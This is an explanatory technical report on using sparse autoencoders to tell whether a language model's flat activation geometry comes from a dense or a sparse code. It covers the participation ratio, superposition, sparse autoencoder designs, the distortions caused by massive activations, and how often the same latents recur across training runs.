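# Using sparse autoencoders to test whether information in model activations is spread out or sparse

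## Two explanations of a flat activation geometry

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one. It represents each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour, usually use SAEs to find directions that people can name.

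In some networks, activations vary about equally in a great many directions. This could happen because each input uses a large share of the features the network represents, where a feature is a property of the input such as "this text is in Korean". It could also happen because each input uses only a few features from a very large set, and different inputs use different ones. Researchers use SAEs to decide between these explanations. An SAE seems well suited to this because it tries to write each activation as a sum of a few feature directions, as the second explanation predicts. How far we can trust the result depends on several checks, and on distinguishing ideas that people often conflate when they use the words "distributed" and "sparse".

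### Activations and their variance

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a list of $d$ numbers called the activation vector. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a layer with 512 neurons in a small model, so each token gave one point in a 512-dimensional space. Millions of tokens give a cloud of points, and the activation geometry is the shape of that cloud.

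The covariance matrix is the coarsest useful description of the shape. To compute it, one subtracts the mean $\mu$ from every activation vector $x$ and averages the products of all pairs of coordinates:

$$C = \mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top\right]$$

The eigenvectors of $C$ are a set of orthogonal axes through the cloud, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the cloud's variance along axis $i$. The participation ratio condenses the eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

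$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

*Stimuli reduce the dimensionality of cortical activity* (2015), a study of neurons in rats, illustrates the participation ratio with three simulated neurons whose joint activity lies mostly on a plane. If the variances along the three axes are 1, 1 and 0, the points lie exactly on a plane and the ratio is 2. Variances of 4, 4 and 1 give a thick disc with a ratio of 81/33, or about 2.5. A ball, with variances of 1, 1 and 1, has a ratio of 3, while a needle, with variances of 100, 1 and 1, has a ratio just over 1. A geometry is flat when many eigenvalues are nearly equal, so that no small set of directions dominates and the participation ratio is a sizeable fraction of $d$.

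If features are directions that add together, a flat geometry rules out a small total number of them. The participation ratio can't exceed the rank of the covariance matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a "softer" version of the rank. If every activation vector were a sum of ten fixed directions, neither the rank nor the ratio could exceed ten. A participation ratio of 300 therefore requires at least 300 feature directions.

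A flat activation geometry does not determine how many of the available features each input activates. In a dense code, each input activates a large share of them, and the variance is spread out because every activation vector is spread out. In a sparse code, each input activates only a few, and the variance is spread out only across a pool of inputs that use different features. Both kinds of code can produce the same covariance matrix because the matrix is an average over the pooled inputs.

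### What "distributed" can mean

The contrast is older than language models. In a long debate about nerve cells, one view is the local code, in which each thing represented has its own neuron. In the 1980s, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued for the opposite view, that every neuron takes part in encoding many concepts and the cooperation is essentially irreducible (Bau, 2024, *Geometry of Distributed Representations*). An intermediate view, which goes back to Barlow in 1961, is that the brain uses sparse and interpretable basis signals. Olshausen and Field turned this idea into a computation in 1996. They decomposed natural images into sparse sums of learned patterns and found a surprising match with the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

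It is tempting to place these codes on one scale from local to distributed. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argues that this is a mistake, using example codes that he borrows from Thorpe. Take four shapes in four colours, sixteen stimuli in all, and neurons that are either on or off:

- A local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape, and one neuron is on at a time.
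- A compositional code needs eight, four for colours and four for shapes, and two are on at a time. Some authors call this a sparse code.
- A dense code needs only four neurons, because four on-off neurons have $2^4 = 16$ patterns.

The eight-neuron code saves space through composition, breaking each stimulus into independent parts. The four-neuron code saves space by assigning arbitrary patterns to whole stimuli, so a weighted sum of the neurons can no longer pick out most colours or shapes. Olah argues that these are different strategies that compete for the same space.

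For the purpose of testing a flat geometry, "distributed" has to come apart into three claims:

- *A feature is spread over many neurons.* This concerns the coordinate axes.
- *Many features are active at once.* This concerns the number of features in use on one input.
- *No short sum of directions captures the input.* This concerns every dictionary of a reasonable size, a dictionary being a set of directions from which one may build sums.

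People often treat spread over neurons as a sign of a dense code. A rotated one-hot code shows that it is no such thing. Suppose a layer of four neurons records which of four languages a text is in, with the four equally common. In a one-hot code the activation vectors are $(1,0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0,0)$ and so on, with one neuron per language. Now rotate the space so that the four vectors become

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

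Every neuron now has a value of the same size on every input, and no single neuron identifies a language. Yet each input still consists of exactly one of the four directions, and its dot product with them is 1 for the right language and 0 for the other three. The rotation doesn't change the eigenvalues, which are ¼, ¼, ¼ and 0, so the participation ratio is still 3. With $d$ languages in $d$ dimensions it would be $d-1$. The geometry is therefore as flat as it could be, even though the code is perfectly sparse.

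So "spread out" and "sparse" are partly compatible descriptions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) make the same observation about any code with orthogonal feature directions, and explain where to expect it. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special; they call this a privileged basis. Word embeddings have no such basis, and neither does the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, so nothing encourages features there to line up with neurons.

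Even with a privileged basis, we can conclude little from neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons still mixed features. Their example of why this happens has one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\frac34 \ln 3$, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that mixes features.

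The other two claims, many active features and no short sum, are easier to confuse, because the number of active features depends on what one counts as a feature. In Thorpe's four-neuron dense code, describing a stimulus takes two directions on average and as many as four if the dictionary has one direction for each neuron, but only one if it has sixteen directions, one for each coloured shape. The activations are the same in both cases. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in a footnote to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild any activation vector from a single direction, because it would contain every possible direction, but it would reveal no structure. The claim that there is no short sum is therefore meaningful only with a limit on the size of the dictionary.

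"Sparse" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model has few features in total, which a flat geometry is already evidence against, or that few features are active on each input, which is the claim at issue. A network with only ten features, all active on every token, would be sparse in the first sense but not the second.

Neither claim determines whether *one given fact is carried by few features*. Thorpe's local code is maximally sparse, with one neuron on at a time, yet the fact that a stimulus is red is spread over four neurons, one for each red shape. With a thousand shapes, it would be spread over a thousand neurons. Olah notes that a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, would easily detect red even though the code has no red feature. Conversely, on a token that activates hundreds of features, a single one might carry the language of the text.

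### Superposition

The sparse explanation involves a very large number of features, often much larger than $d$, but at most $d$ directions can be mutually orthogonal in $d$ dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues set out, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using almost orthogonal directions.

The price is interference. If $n$ features with strengths $x_1,\dots,x_n$ have directions $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the activation vector is $h = \sum_j x_j w_j$. Reading feature $i$ back with a dot product gives

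$$w_i \cdot h = \|w_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j$$

The sum on the right is the disturbance from all the other features. Only features active on the input contribute to it, so it is small when few are active. A nonlinear function with a negative offset can then remove it.

The smallest case has two features in one dimension, with directions $+1$ and $-1$, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. When only one feature is active, the sign of $h$ shows which one and the size shows how strongly. When both are active at full strength, $h$ is zero and both are lost. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, exactly one is active on 9.5% of inputs and both on 0.25%. The features therefore interfere on only about one in forty of the inputs where either is active, and the network stores two features in one dimension, though this would be useless if both were always active.

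Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to observe this trade-off. Each network had to compress artificial features, each of them zero with a fixed probability, into a narrower layer and then reconstruct them. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis would. With sparser features, the networks represented more of them, at angles other than 90 degrees. Networks without a nonlinearity at the output did not do this at any level of sparsity.

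Olah explains the underlying limit by counting states. A layer of $d$ neurons can represent a number of distinct states exponential in $d$, and $n$ features that combine freely need a number of states exponential in $n$, so $n$ cannot exceed $d$. If most combinations never occur, the unused states can represent more features. More exactly, compressed sensing shows that recovering a list of $n$ numbers, of which only $k$ are non-zero, takes on the order of $k\log(n/k)$ measurements, which can be far fewer than $n$.

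Superposition therefore requires sparsity, but a code can be sparse without superposition, as in the rotated one-hot code, which has exactly as many features as dimensions. Toy networks clearly show superposition, but Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Mixed neurons can arise without superposition, and methods like SAEs can return interpretable directions even where it is absent, so finding such directions does not establish that the network has more features than dimensions.

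### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list $z$ of $m$ numbers, where $m$, the width of the dictionary, is usually several times $d$. The decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = b + W_{\text{dec}}\,z = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i v_i$$

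Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets many entries to zero, $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and $v_i$ is column $i$ of the decoder matrix. A latent is one entry $z_i$ of $z$ together with its direction $v_i$, and it is active when $z_i$ is above zero. Much of the literature uses "feature" both for what the autoencoder finds and for what the network represents. This report calls the first a "latent" and the second a "feature", to avoid assuming that they are the same. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from 512 neurons.

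Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$. A convenient way to report the result is the explained variance, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. On its own this goal is too easy, since about $d$ active latents are enough to rebuild anything. The constraint has to come from L0, the average number of latents active on one input. L0 is a count, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot reduce it directly. The original SAEs penalise the sum of the latents' values instead, the L1 norm:

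$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The decoder directions must have unit length. Otherwise, training could shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen every $v_i$ to match, which would lower the penalty without making the $z_i$ sparser.

L1 is an imperfect substitute for the number of active latents. Suppose the data contain a single direction with true strength $a$. Minimising $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the penalty pulls every active latent below its proper value. Later designs were meant to remove this shrinkage. The TopK design, which Gao and colleagues scaled up to 16 million latents on GPT-4, goes back to *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) let the number of active latents vary between inputs. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gave each latent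 a learned threshold and trained on L0 itself, using an approximate gradient because L0 has no useful one.

| Design | Latents that stay active | What the experimenter sets | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All with a positive value | The penalty $\lambda$ | Varies; the average depends on $\lambda$ |
| TopK | The $k$ largest | $k$ | $k$ |
| BatchTopK | The $B \times k$ largest across a batch of $B$ inputs | $k$ | Varies around an average of $k$ |
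| JumpReLU | All above their own threshold $\theta_i$ | The penalty on L0 | Varies; the average depends on the penalty |

These differences matter when someone cites an SAE's sparsity as evidence. In TopK and BatchTopK the experimenter chooses the average number of active latents, and in the other two a penalty pushes it down, so the training setup produces the small L0. The quality of the reconstruction at that L0 can count as a finding. BatchTopK gives a little more information, because the number of active latents can vary between tokens. Bussmann and colleagues found a single active latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others, with the lowest counts on the beginning-of-text token, where there is little to represent.

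### Why an autoencoder might decide, and how to test it

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind the method. A network computes features of its input, each feature is a single direction, the features present on an input add linearly, and only a few of them are active at once. If all of this holds, some dictionary will reconstruct the activations accurately at a small L0, and training may find it. If the code is dense, explained variance should rise only slowly with L0. An SAE can in principle reveal this difference when the covariance cannot, because it reconstructs each input separately and is therefore sensitive to which directions occur together. For example, a dictionary can reconstruct the rotated one-hot code exactly with one active latent per input, but a dictionary of moderate size cannot reconstruct a round Gaussian cloud with the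 same dimension and covariance nearly as well with so few latents.

However, each assumption can fail independently. Barez and colleagues regard the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, such as feature manifolds, in which a curved set of vectors such as a circle represents one quantity. Specific designs add further assumptions. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that BatchTopK amounts to assuming that the number of active latents on each input is drawn independently from the same distribution, which is implausible for successive words of a text. The encoder is also deliberately weak. Bricken and colleagues preferred a single matrix and a ReLU to stronger classical algorithms partly because those might recover features that the network itself cannot use. A poor reconstruction may therefore result from the encoder's limits rather than from how the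 activations represent information.

A good one is no easier to interpret, since an SAE will return short sums for any data it is trained on. Bricken and colleagues themselves took no position on whether networks are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. A test that allows for these weaknesses runs in this order:

1. Measure the covariance spectrum, to establish that the geometry is flat in the first place.
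2. Train SAEs over a range of L0 values, because a single setting fixes part of the answer in advance.
3. Run the same analysis on control data, built to lack the structure in question, and compare.
4. Retrain from other random starting points and see whether the same latents come back.
5. Count the latents and the length of the whole description, because a wide enough dictionary makes any code look sparse.
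6. Look for feature manifolds and other structure that fits neither explanation.
7. Find where the particular piece of information of interest is held, which the sparsity of the code as a whole leaves open.

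## Measuring the geometry and what it leaves undecided

A short calculation shows which facts about the features survive the averaging in the covariance matrix.

### The covariance of a sum of features

Suppose each activation vector is a sum of $n$ features, $x = \sum_j s_j w_j$. The direction $w_j$ has unit length, and the strength $s_j$ varies from input to input and is zero when the feature is inactive. If the strengths are independent of one another, the cross terms between different features average to zero after we subtract the mean, which leaves

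$$C = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}(s_j)\, w_j w_j^\top$$

A feature contributes only its direction and variance to the covariance matrix. A feature that is active with probability $p$, always at strength $a$, has variance $a^2p(1-p)$. One that is active on half of all inputs at strength 2 has a variance of 1, and so does one that is active on 1% of inputs at strength 10.05. Replacing every feature of the first kind with one of the second kind would turn a dense code into a sparse one without changing the matrix's eigenvalues.

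Three artificial data sets in 100 dimensions make the point concrete:

- *The Gaussian cloud* has 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates of equal variance. It has no features, and it looks the same from every direction.
- *The 100-feature code* has 100 features at right angles. Each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, at strength 1.
- *The 3,200-feature code* has 3,200 features in random directions. Each is active with probability 1/160, independently and at strength 1, so about 20 are active on a typical input.

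In the first two, the covariance is a multiple of the identity matrix and the participation ratio is exactly 100. For the third, we need the sum of the eigenvalues, which is proportional to $n$, and the sum of their squares, which is proportional to $\sum_{j,k}(w_j\cdot w_k)^2$. A unit vector has a squared dot product of 1 with itself and, on average, $1/d$ with another random unit vector. Hence

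$$PR \approx \frac{n^2}{n + n(n-1)/d} = \frac{nd}{n+d-1}$$

With $n = 3{,}200$ and $d = 100$, the ratio is 97. In practice nobody could tell this from 100, because real features differ in variance by far more than it takes to move the ratio by three. The probability $p$ cancels, so the ratio would still be 97 if 1,600 of the 3,200 features were active on each input instead of 20.

By the same formula, ten random features give a ratio of about 9, a hundred give 50, a thousand give 91 and ten thousand give 99. A spectrum flat enough to give a ratio of 97 therefore rules out a small number of features, but the ratio is nearly useless for counting a large number because it levels off at $d$. The ratio also rules out a small number only if the features are one-dimensional, since a single variable can trace a curve that bends through all 100 dimensions.

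A steep spectrum doesn't settle whether the code is sparse either. The derivation assumed that feature strengths are independent, but real features often occur together. For example, words about law tend to appear in the same documents. The covariance is then $WSW^\top$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $S$ is the covariance of the strengths, and a group of features that rise and fall together can produce one large eigenvalue. Features with very unequal variances also steepen the spectrum. Either could happen even if only a few features are active per input.

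### Where the three data sets differ

The difference lies in higher moments, which describe the shape of the distribution beyond its variance. The most convenient is excess kurtosis. To compute it, take the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divide by the squared variance, and subtract 3. Excess kurtosis is zero for a Gaussian variable and positive for one that usually stays near its mean but occasionally moves far from it, as the strength of a rare feature does.

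To measure it, project the activation vectors onto a unit direction $u$ and write $c_j = u\cdot w_j$ for the overlap with feature $j$. For independent features of equal strength and frequency, the excess kurtosis of the projection is

$$K(u) = \left(\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6\right)\frac{\sum_j c_j^4}{\left(\sum_j c_j^2\right)^2}$$

The bracket is the excess kurtosis of one feature's strength, and the fraction measures how much the projection mixes different features. For the 3,200-feature code the bracket is about 155. Along a random direction, $\sum_j c_j^2$ is about $n/d = 32$ and $\sum_j c_j^4$ is about $3n/(d(d+2)) = 0.94$, so the projection's excess kurtosis is $155 \times 0.94/32^2 \approx 0.14$. Along one of the true features, the feature's overlap of 1 with itself adds 1 to both sums, so the excess kurtosis is $155\times 1.94/33^2 \approx 0.28$.

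| Data set | Participation ratio | Excess kurtosis, random direction | Excess kurtosis, true feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian cloud | 100 | 0 | No features |
| 100-feature code | 100 | 2.8 | 95 |
| 3,200-feature code | 97 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

So the information is there, but it's faint for the 3,200-feature code because every projection adds up about 20 active features, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a Gaussian. Sampling error makes it even harder to detect. The measured kurtosis of Gaussian data fluctuates by about $\sqrt{24/N}$ for $N$ inputs, which is 0.05 for 10,000 inputs and 0.22 for 500. The true directions also aren't known beforehand, and a search through many directions will turn up some with high kurtosis by chance.

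Positive excess kurtosis is also easy to over-interpret. Most of the 0.14 along random directions comes from variation in the number of active features. If exactly 20 were active on every input, a random direction would have almost no excess kurtosis, while a true feature would still have about 0.13. A Gaussian cloud whose overall variance fluctuates between inputs by about 22% would also have roughly 0.14 in every direction, even though it contains no features. Evidence for sparse features therefore has to come from some directions standing out from the rest. An SAE in effect searches for such directions, and testing whether it can find the 3,200 here requires a comparison with control data.

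### Too few samples, and whitening

Even the participation ratio is easy to get wrong. With $N$ inputs, chance correlations between coordinates make the estimated eigenvalues more unequal than the true ones. For an isotropic Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, they add about $d^2/N$ to a sum of squared eigenvalues that should be $d$, so the measured ratio is about

$$PR_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{d^2}{d + d^2/N} = \frac{dN}{N+d}$$

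With as many inputs as dimensions, a perfectly round cloud of activations appears to have half its true dimensionality. Getting within 10% of the true value requires nine times as many inputs as dimensions. It requires more if the inputs are neighbouring tokens from the same documents, because those aren't independent.

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* gives a more general rule. If an experimenter samples $P$ inputs and $Q$ neurons from much larger populations, then on average

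$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac1P + \frac1Q + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}$$

provided that the centred data have rows and columns of uniform length and all three quantities are large. In an artificial network, where every neuron is available, the $1/Q$ term drops out. The bias comes from terms in which an input is multiplied by itself, and the paper's corrected estimator averages only over products of distinct inputs and distinct neurons. One of its tests used Llama 3, a language model from Meta, with 483 sentences in each of nine languages and 4,096-dimensional activations. By the formula above, even a round cloud would show a ratio of only about 432 with that many sentences, and about 47 with a tenth of them. At a tenth, the ordinary estimate was indeed far too low, although it preserved the overall pattern across layers, a rise towards the middle of the network and a fall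 after it. The corrected estimate hardly changed with the number of sentences.

Undersampling lowers the ratio, so if one compares the ratio with $d$, undersampling can make a flat geometry look uneven, but not the reverse. Comparing it with the number of samples could be badly misleading, because 47 dimensions from 48 sentences would look almost perfectly flat.

Whitening flattens the spectrum. It rotates the data onto the eigenvectors and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which turns any full-rank covariance into the identity matrix. A needle-shaped cloud with a ratio just above 1 becomes a ball with a ratio of $d$. Some researchers whiten activations before training SAEs, and a flat spectrum measured after that step reflects the whitening. Milder steps, such as dividing each activation vector by its length, also change the spectrum. It is safest to measure the raw activations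 first and then report what each step changed.

### One dominant direction

A single direction that carries most of the variance causes a much larger distortion. If $q_i$ is the share of the total variance along axis $i$, the participation ratio equals $1/\sum_i q_i^2$. Suppose the first principal component, the axis with the largest variance, holds 97%. Its squared share contributes 0.941 to the sum. The ratio is then 1.062 if the remaining 3% lies on a single second axis, and 1.063 if it is spread evenly over 99 axes. The ratio therefore barely depends on how variance is distributed across the other 99 dimensions, where nearly all of the features may be.

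In language models, a single component often holds most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the residual stream at the middle layer of ten models, from GPT-2 and the small Pythia models to Llama-3.1-70B, and found that the first component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are very large values at a few coordinates and a few token positions. These values depend little on the text and attract attention from other tokens.

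The first component's share of the variance depends on which tokens one includes. In GPT-2, leaving out the first token of every sequence cut that share from 97% to 4%. No single axis then held more than 4%, so the participation ratio must have risen from about 1.07 to at least 25. Llama-3.1-8B behaved the same way. In Pythia-1.4B, however, the share only fell from 96% to 92%, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7%, because the massive activations in those models also occur at later positions. The share also depends on the layer. In Pythia-160M, the first component held 5% of the variance of the token embeddings, 93% in the layers just before the middle, and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it stayed at about 4 to 5% throughout.

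The dominant direction also spoils explained variance. Let $w_1$ be the first component's share, and call everything outside it the remainder. The total unexplained fraction is a weighted average,

$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\,U_{\text{first}} + (1-w_1)\,U_{\text{remainder}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the first component almost perfectly, so $U_{\text{remainder}}$ is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported unexplained fraction. Delisle and Tan confirmed this to within 0.2% with TopK SAEs that had four times as many latents as dimensions and 64 active latents per token. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the remainder unexplained, which is nearly 900 times the unexplained fraction of the total.

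| Model | First component's share | Total unexplained | Remainder unexplained | Remainder unexplained, component removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

Almost all of the 99.96% comes from one direction, so it is poor evidence for a sparse code. The remainder gives some evidence, though weaker than that figure suggests. With 64 coefficients per token outside the first component, the best fixed set of principal axes left 54% of GPT-2's remainder unexplained, and choosing the 64 largest principal coefficients separately for each token left 36%. The SAE left 14%. Learned, overlapping directions clearly describe these activations better than orthogonal ones.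 But the SAE could choose from four times as many directions as the space has dimensions, so we'd need to know how well a dictionary that large does on data without sparse features.

#### Why the most important latents did not come back

Delisle and Tan also ranked latents by importance, measured by how much the model's prediction loss increased when they set a latent to zero. They trained SAEs from different random starting points and counted a latent as recurring if an SAE from another starting point had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, the most important latents were less reliable by this measure than randomly chosen ones. About 47 of the top 50 had no match, while about 27 would be expected to have none in a random set of 50. Four other models with a strongly dominant component gave similar results. In the two Gemma models, where the component is weakest,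 87% and 92% of the top latents recurred.

The explanation is a small piece of geometry. Suppose the signal is $a\,v$, a single direction $v$ with a positive strength $a$. An SAE can represent it with one latent along $v$. It can also use two latents that lean away from $v$ in opposite directions:

$$v_\pm = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u, \qquad a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(v_+ + v_-)$$

where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. The sideways parts cancel and the reconstruction is exact. Since any $u$ will do, different training runs find different pairs, and TopK training has no reason to prefer one solution to another so long as the active latents fit within the limit.

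This also explains why such latents seem so important. At $\theta = 60°$, deleting one of the pair leaves a squared error of $a^2$, the same as deleting both. Three quarters of that error lies along $u$, a direction absent from the original signal, because the deleted latent no longer cancels the other's contribution there. Delisle and Tan tested this by deleting only the sideways part of each top latent, which keeps the first component intact. This reproduced 88 to 100% of the harm in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

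The number of latents involved is perhaps the more serious problem for a test of sparsity. On GPT-2's massive-activation tokens, 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with the first component, so a one-dimensional signal took up nearly all the latents allowed to be active. L0 therefore doesn't measure how many features the model uses on these tokens.

A penalty on the size of the latents' values should discourage this, because the pair's values sum to $a/\cos\theta$, while the value of a single aligned latent is only $a$. Adding an L1 penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, and changed the number of active latents and the error on the remainder by less than 1% each. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had recurrence rates of 95 to 100% in all eight models compared. BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU without a learned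 threshold had the same problem as TopK in the models with the most dominant components.

The penalty didn't work quite as the simple two-latent picture suggests, though, because a single aligned latent did not replace the ones partly aligned with the first component. The number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to about 1,300, and they still made up 73% of the top 50, although the training runs now agreed on them. The penalty is also hard to set. In a second GPT-2 experiment, which limited the size of each training step's gradient, the same nominal penalty switched off nearly every latent.

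#### Removing the component

The more direct correction, which Delisle and Tan call a bypass, is to subtract the first component from the activations, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the models where the top latents had been unreliable, the recurrence of those latents rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error on the remainder fell in every model tested, by 0.8 to 33.9%, and fell by far the most in Qwen-2.5-7B. In that model, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction also harmed predictions 44% less than before.

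The bypass uses one extra number per token, the coefficient of the removed component. When Delisle and Tan reduced the number of active latents to 63 to compensate, 68 to 80% of the improvement remained in three models and 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so the extra number explains only part of the gain. For an already trained SAE, excluding latents aligned with the first component from the ranking is enough. This removed only 0.7 to 3.9% of the latents in use, and the new top 50 recurred at rates of 77.5 to 96%.

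Some of the instability depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's positive values with other positive values from the same latent, rather than with zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred even without the bypass, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. Across the whole dictionary, recurrence stayed between 44 and 68% after the correction, so the dominant direction explains why the most important latents are unstable but not why so many ordinary ones are.

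Other remedies also have side effects. Whitening Qwen's activations reduced the error on the remainder by 39%, about as much as the bypass did, but more than doubled the total error. Leaving large-norm tokens out of training is safe only if they are also left out of the evaluation. When a GPT-2 SAE trained without them was tested on all tokens, its errors in the remainder were 77 times as large as the variance it was supposed to explain.

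These effects vary in size across published SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs from Google, the fraction of variance left unexplained was typically about twice as large outside the first component as in total. For Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, it was only 2 to 5% larger. The OpenAI SAEs normalise each token first, and for one of them this ratio was 1.03 in the normalised space but 10.9 in the original activation space. Reports of explained variance therefore need to state which space and tokens the figure refers to.

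### Effective rank and dead latents

Some studies report nearly full-dimensional residual streams in the same kinds of models. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that the residual stream and the outputs of MLP layers, which process each token separately, had an effective rank of around 90% of the available dimensions. The outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, had an effective rank of only about 60%. The pattern held in GPT-2, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3.

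This is less of a contradiction with Delisle and Tan than it appears. Effective rank uses the singular values of the centred activation matrix, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal axes. One divides them by their sum to get fractions $p_k$ and computes

$$\text{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

Effective rank can be much higher than the participation ratio because it uses standard deviations, which are much less unequal than variances. If one of 100 dimensions has 97% of the variance and the others share the rest equally, the participation ratio is 1.06 but the effective rank is about 36. Wang and colleagues also excluded activation vectors whose lengths were more than five standard deviations from the mean, which would remove many massive activations. A residual stream can therefore have an effective rank of 90% and a participation ratio near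 1, and neither figure means much unless the measure and the treatment of outliers are also reported.

Attention outputs are also less flat on other measures. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the top 39% of their dimensions reversed over 99% of the increase in prediction loss caused by removing the outputs. The residual stream needed 97% of its dimensions for the same recovery. Wang and colleagues traced much of the difference to the matrix that combines the outputs of the separate attention heads, which heavily shrinks some directions.

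The shape of the activations also affects SAE training. Wang and colleagues compared the published Llama Scope SAEs and found more dead latents (those that never activate over 10 million tokens) where the activations had lower effective rank. An SAE normally starts with random directions in the full space, so if the data occupy only part of that space, many of the directions match the data poorly at the start. They instead initialised the latents inside the subspace spanned by the directions with the largest singular values. Together with an optimiser suited to sparse updates, this reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents.

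Dead latents can mislead anyone using an SAE to estimate how many features a network has. In a million-latent SAE with 87% dead, only about 130,000 latents are active. The starting directions alone can make that much difference, so the low count doesn't show that the network has run out of features to find. The problem is likely to be worst in attention outputs because their activations are less flat. The case for a large set of features is also weakest there.

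### Sparse codes with and without a flat spectrum

In the artificial data sets, sparsity and flatness were independent by design. Whether they go together in trained networks is an empirical question, and Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) give an example where they did in *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*. They trained autoencoders with a hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on images from four simulated environments. One version was trained only to reconstruct the images, and the other also had a penalty that made its hidden activity sparse. In the sparse version, many neurons came to respond only in one or two places in the environment, much like place cells in the rat hippocampus. A linear decoder could recover the location equally well from both versions.

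To measure the geometry, Amil and colleagues fitted a power law to the eigenvalues of the hidden activity, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$, between the 10th and 100th components. An exponent of zero means a flat spectrum. The dense autoencoders had exponents close to 1, while the spectra of the sparse ones were almost flat. A spectrum that followed $1/i$ exactly over 1,000 dimensions would have a participation ratio of only 34.

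It would be wrong to conclude that sparsity produces flatness, because the penalty asked for both. It was

$$\frac{\lambda}{mn}\left\| I_n - Z^\top Z\right\|_F$$

where $Z$ holds the activity of $n$ neurons on a batch of $m$ images and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The diagonal part pushes all neurons towards the same total activity, and the off-diagonal part pushes each pair towards zero overlap. Since the neurons' outputs cannot be negative, two of them have zero overlap only if they are never active on the same image, which is how the penalty makes the code sparse. But a matrix $Z^\top Z$ close to the identity also means a nearly flat spectrum. Amil and colleagues themselves describe the penalty as a form of "sparse whitening". Their experiment shows that a trained network can have a code that is both sparse and flat, which is useful to know, but leaves open whether a network would arrive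 at one without being pushed.

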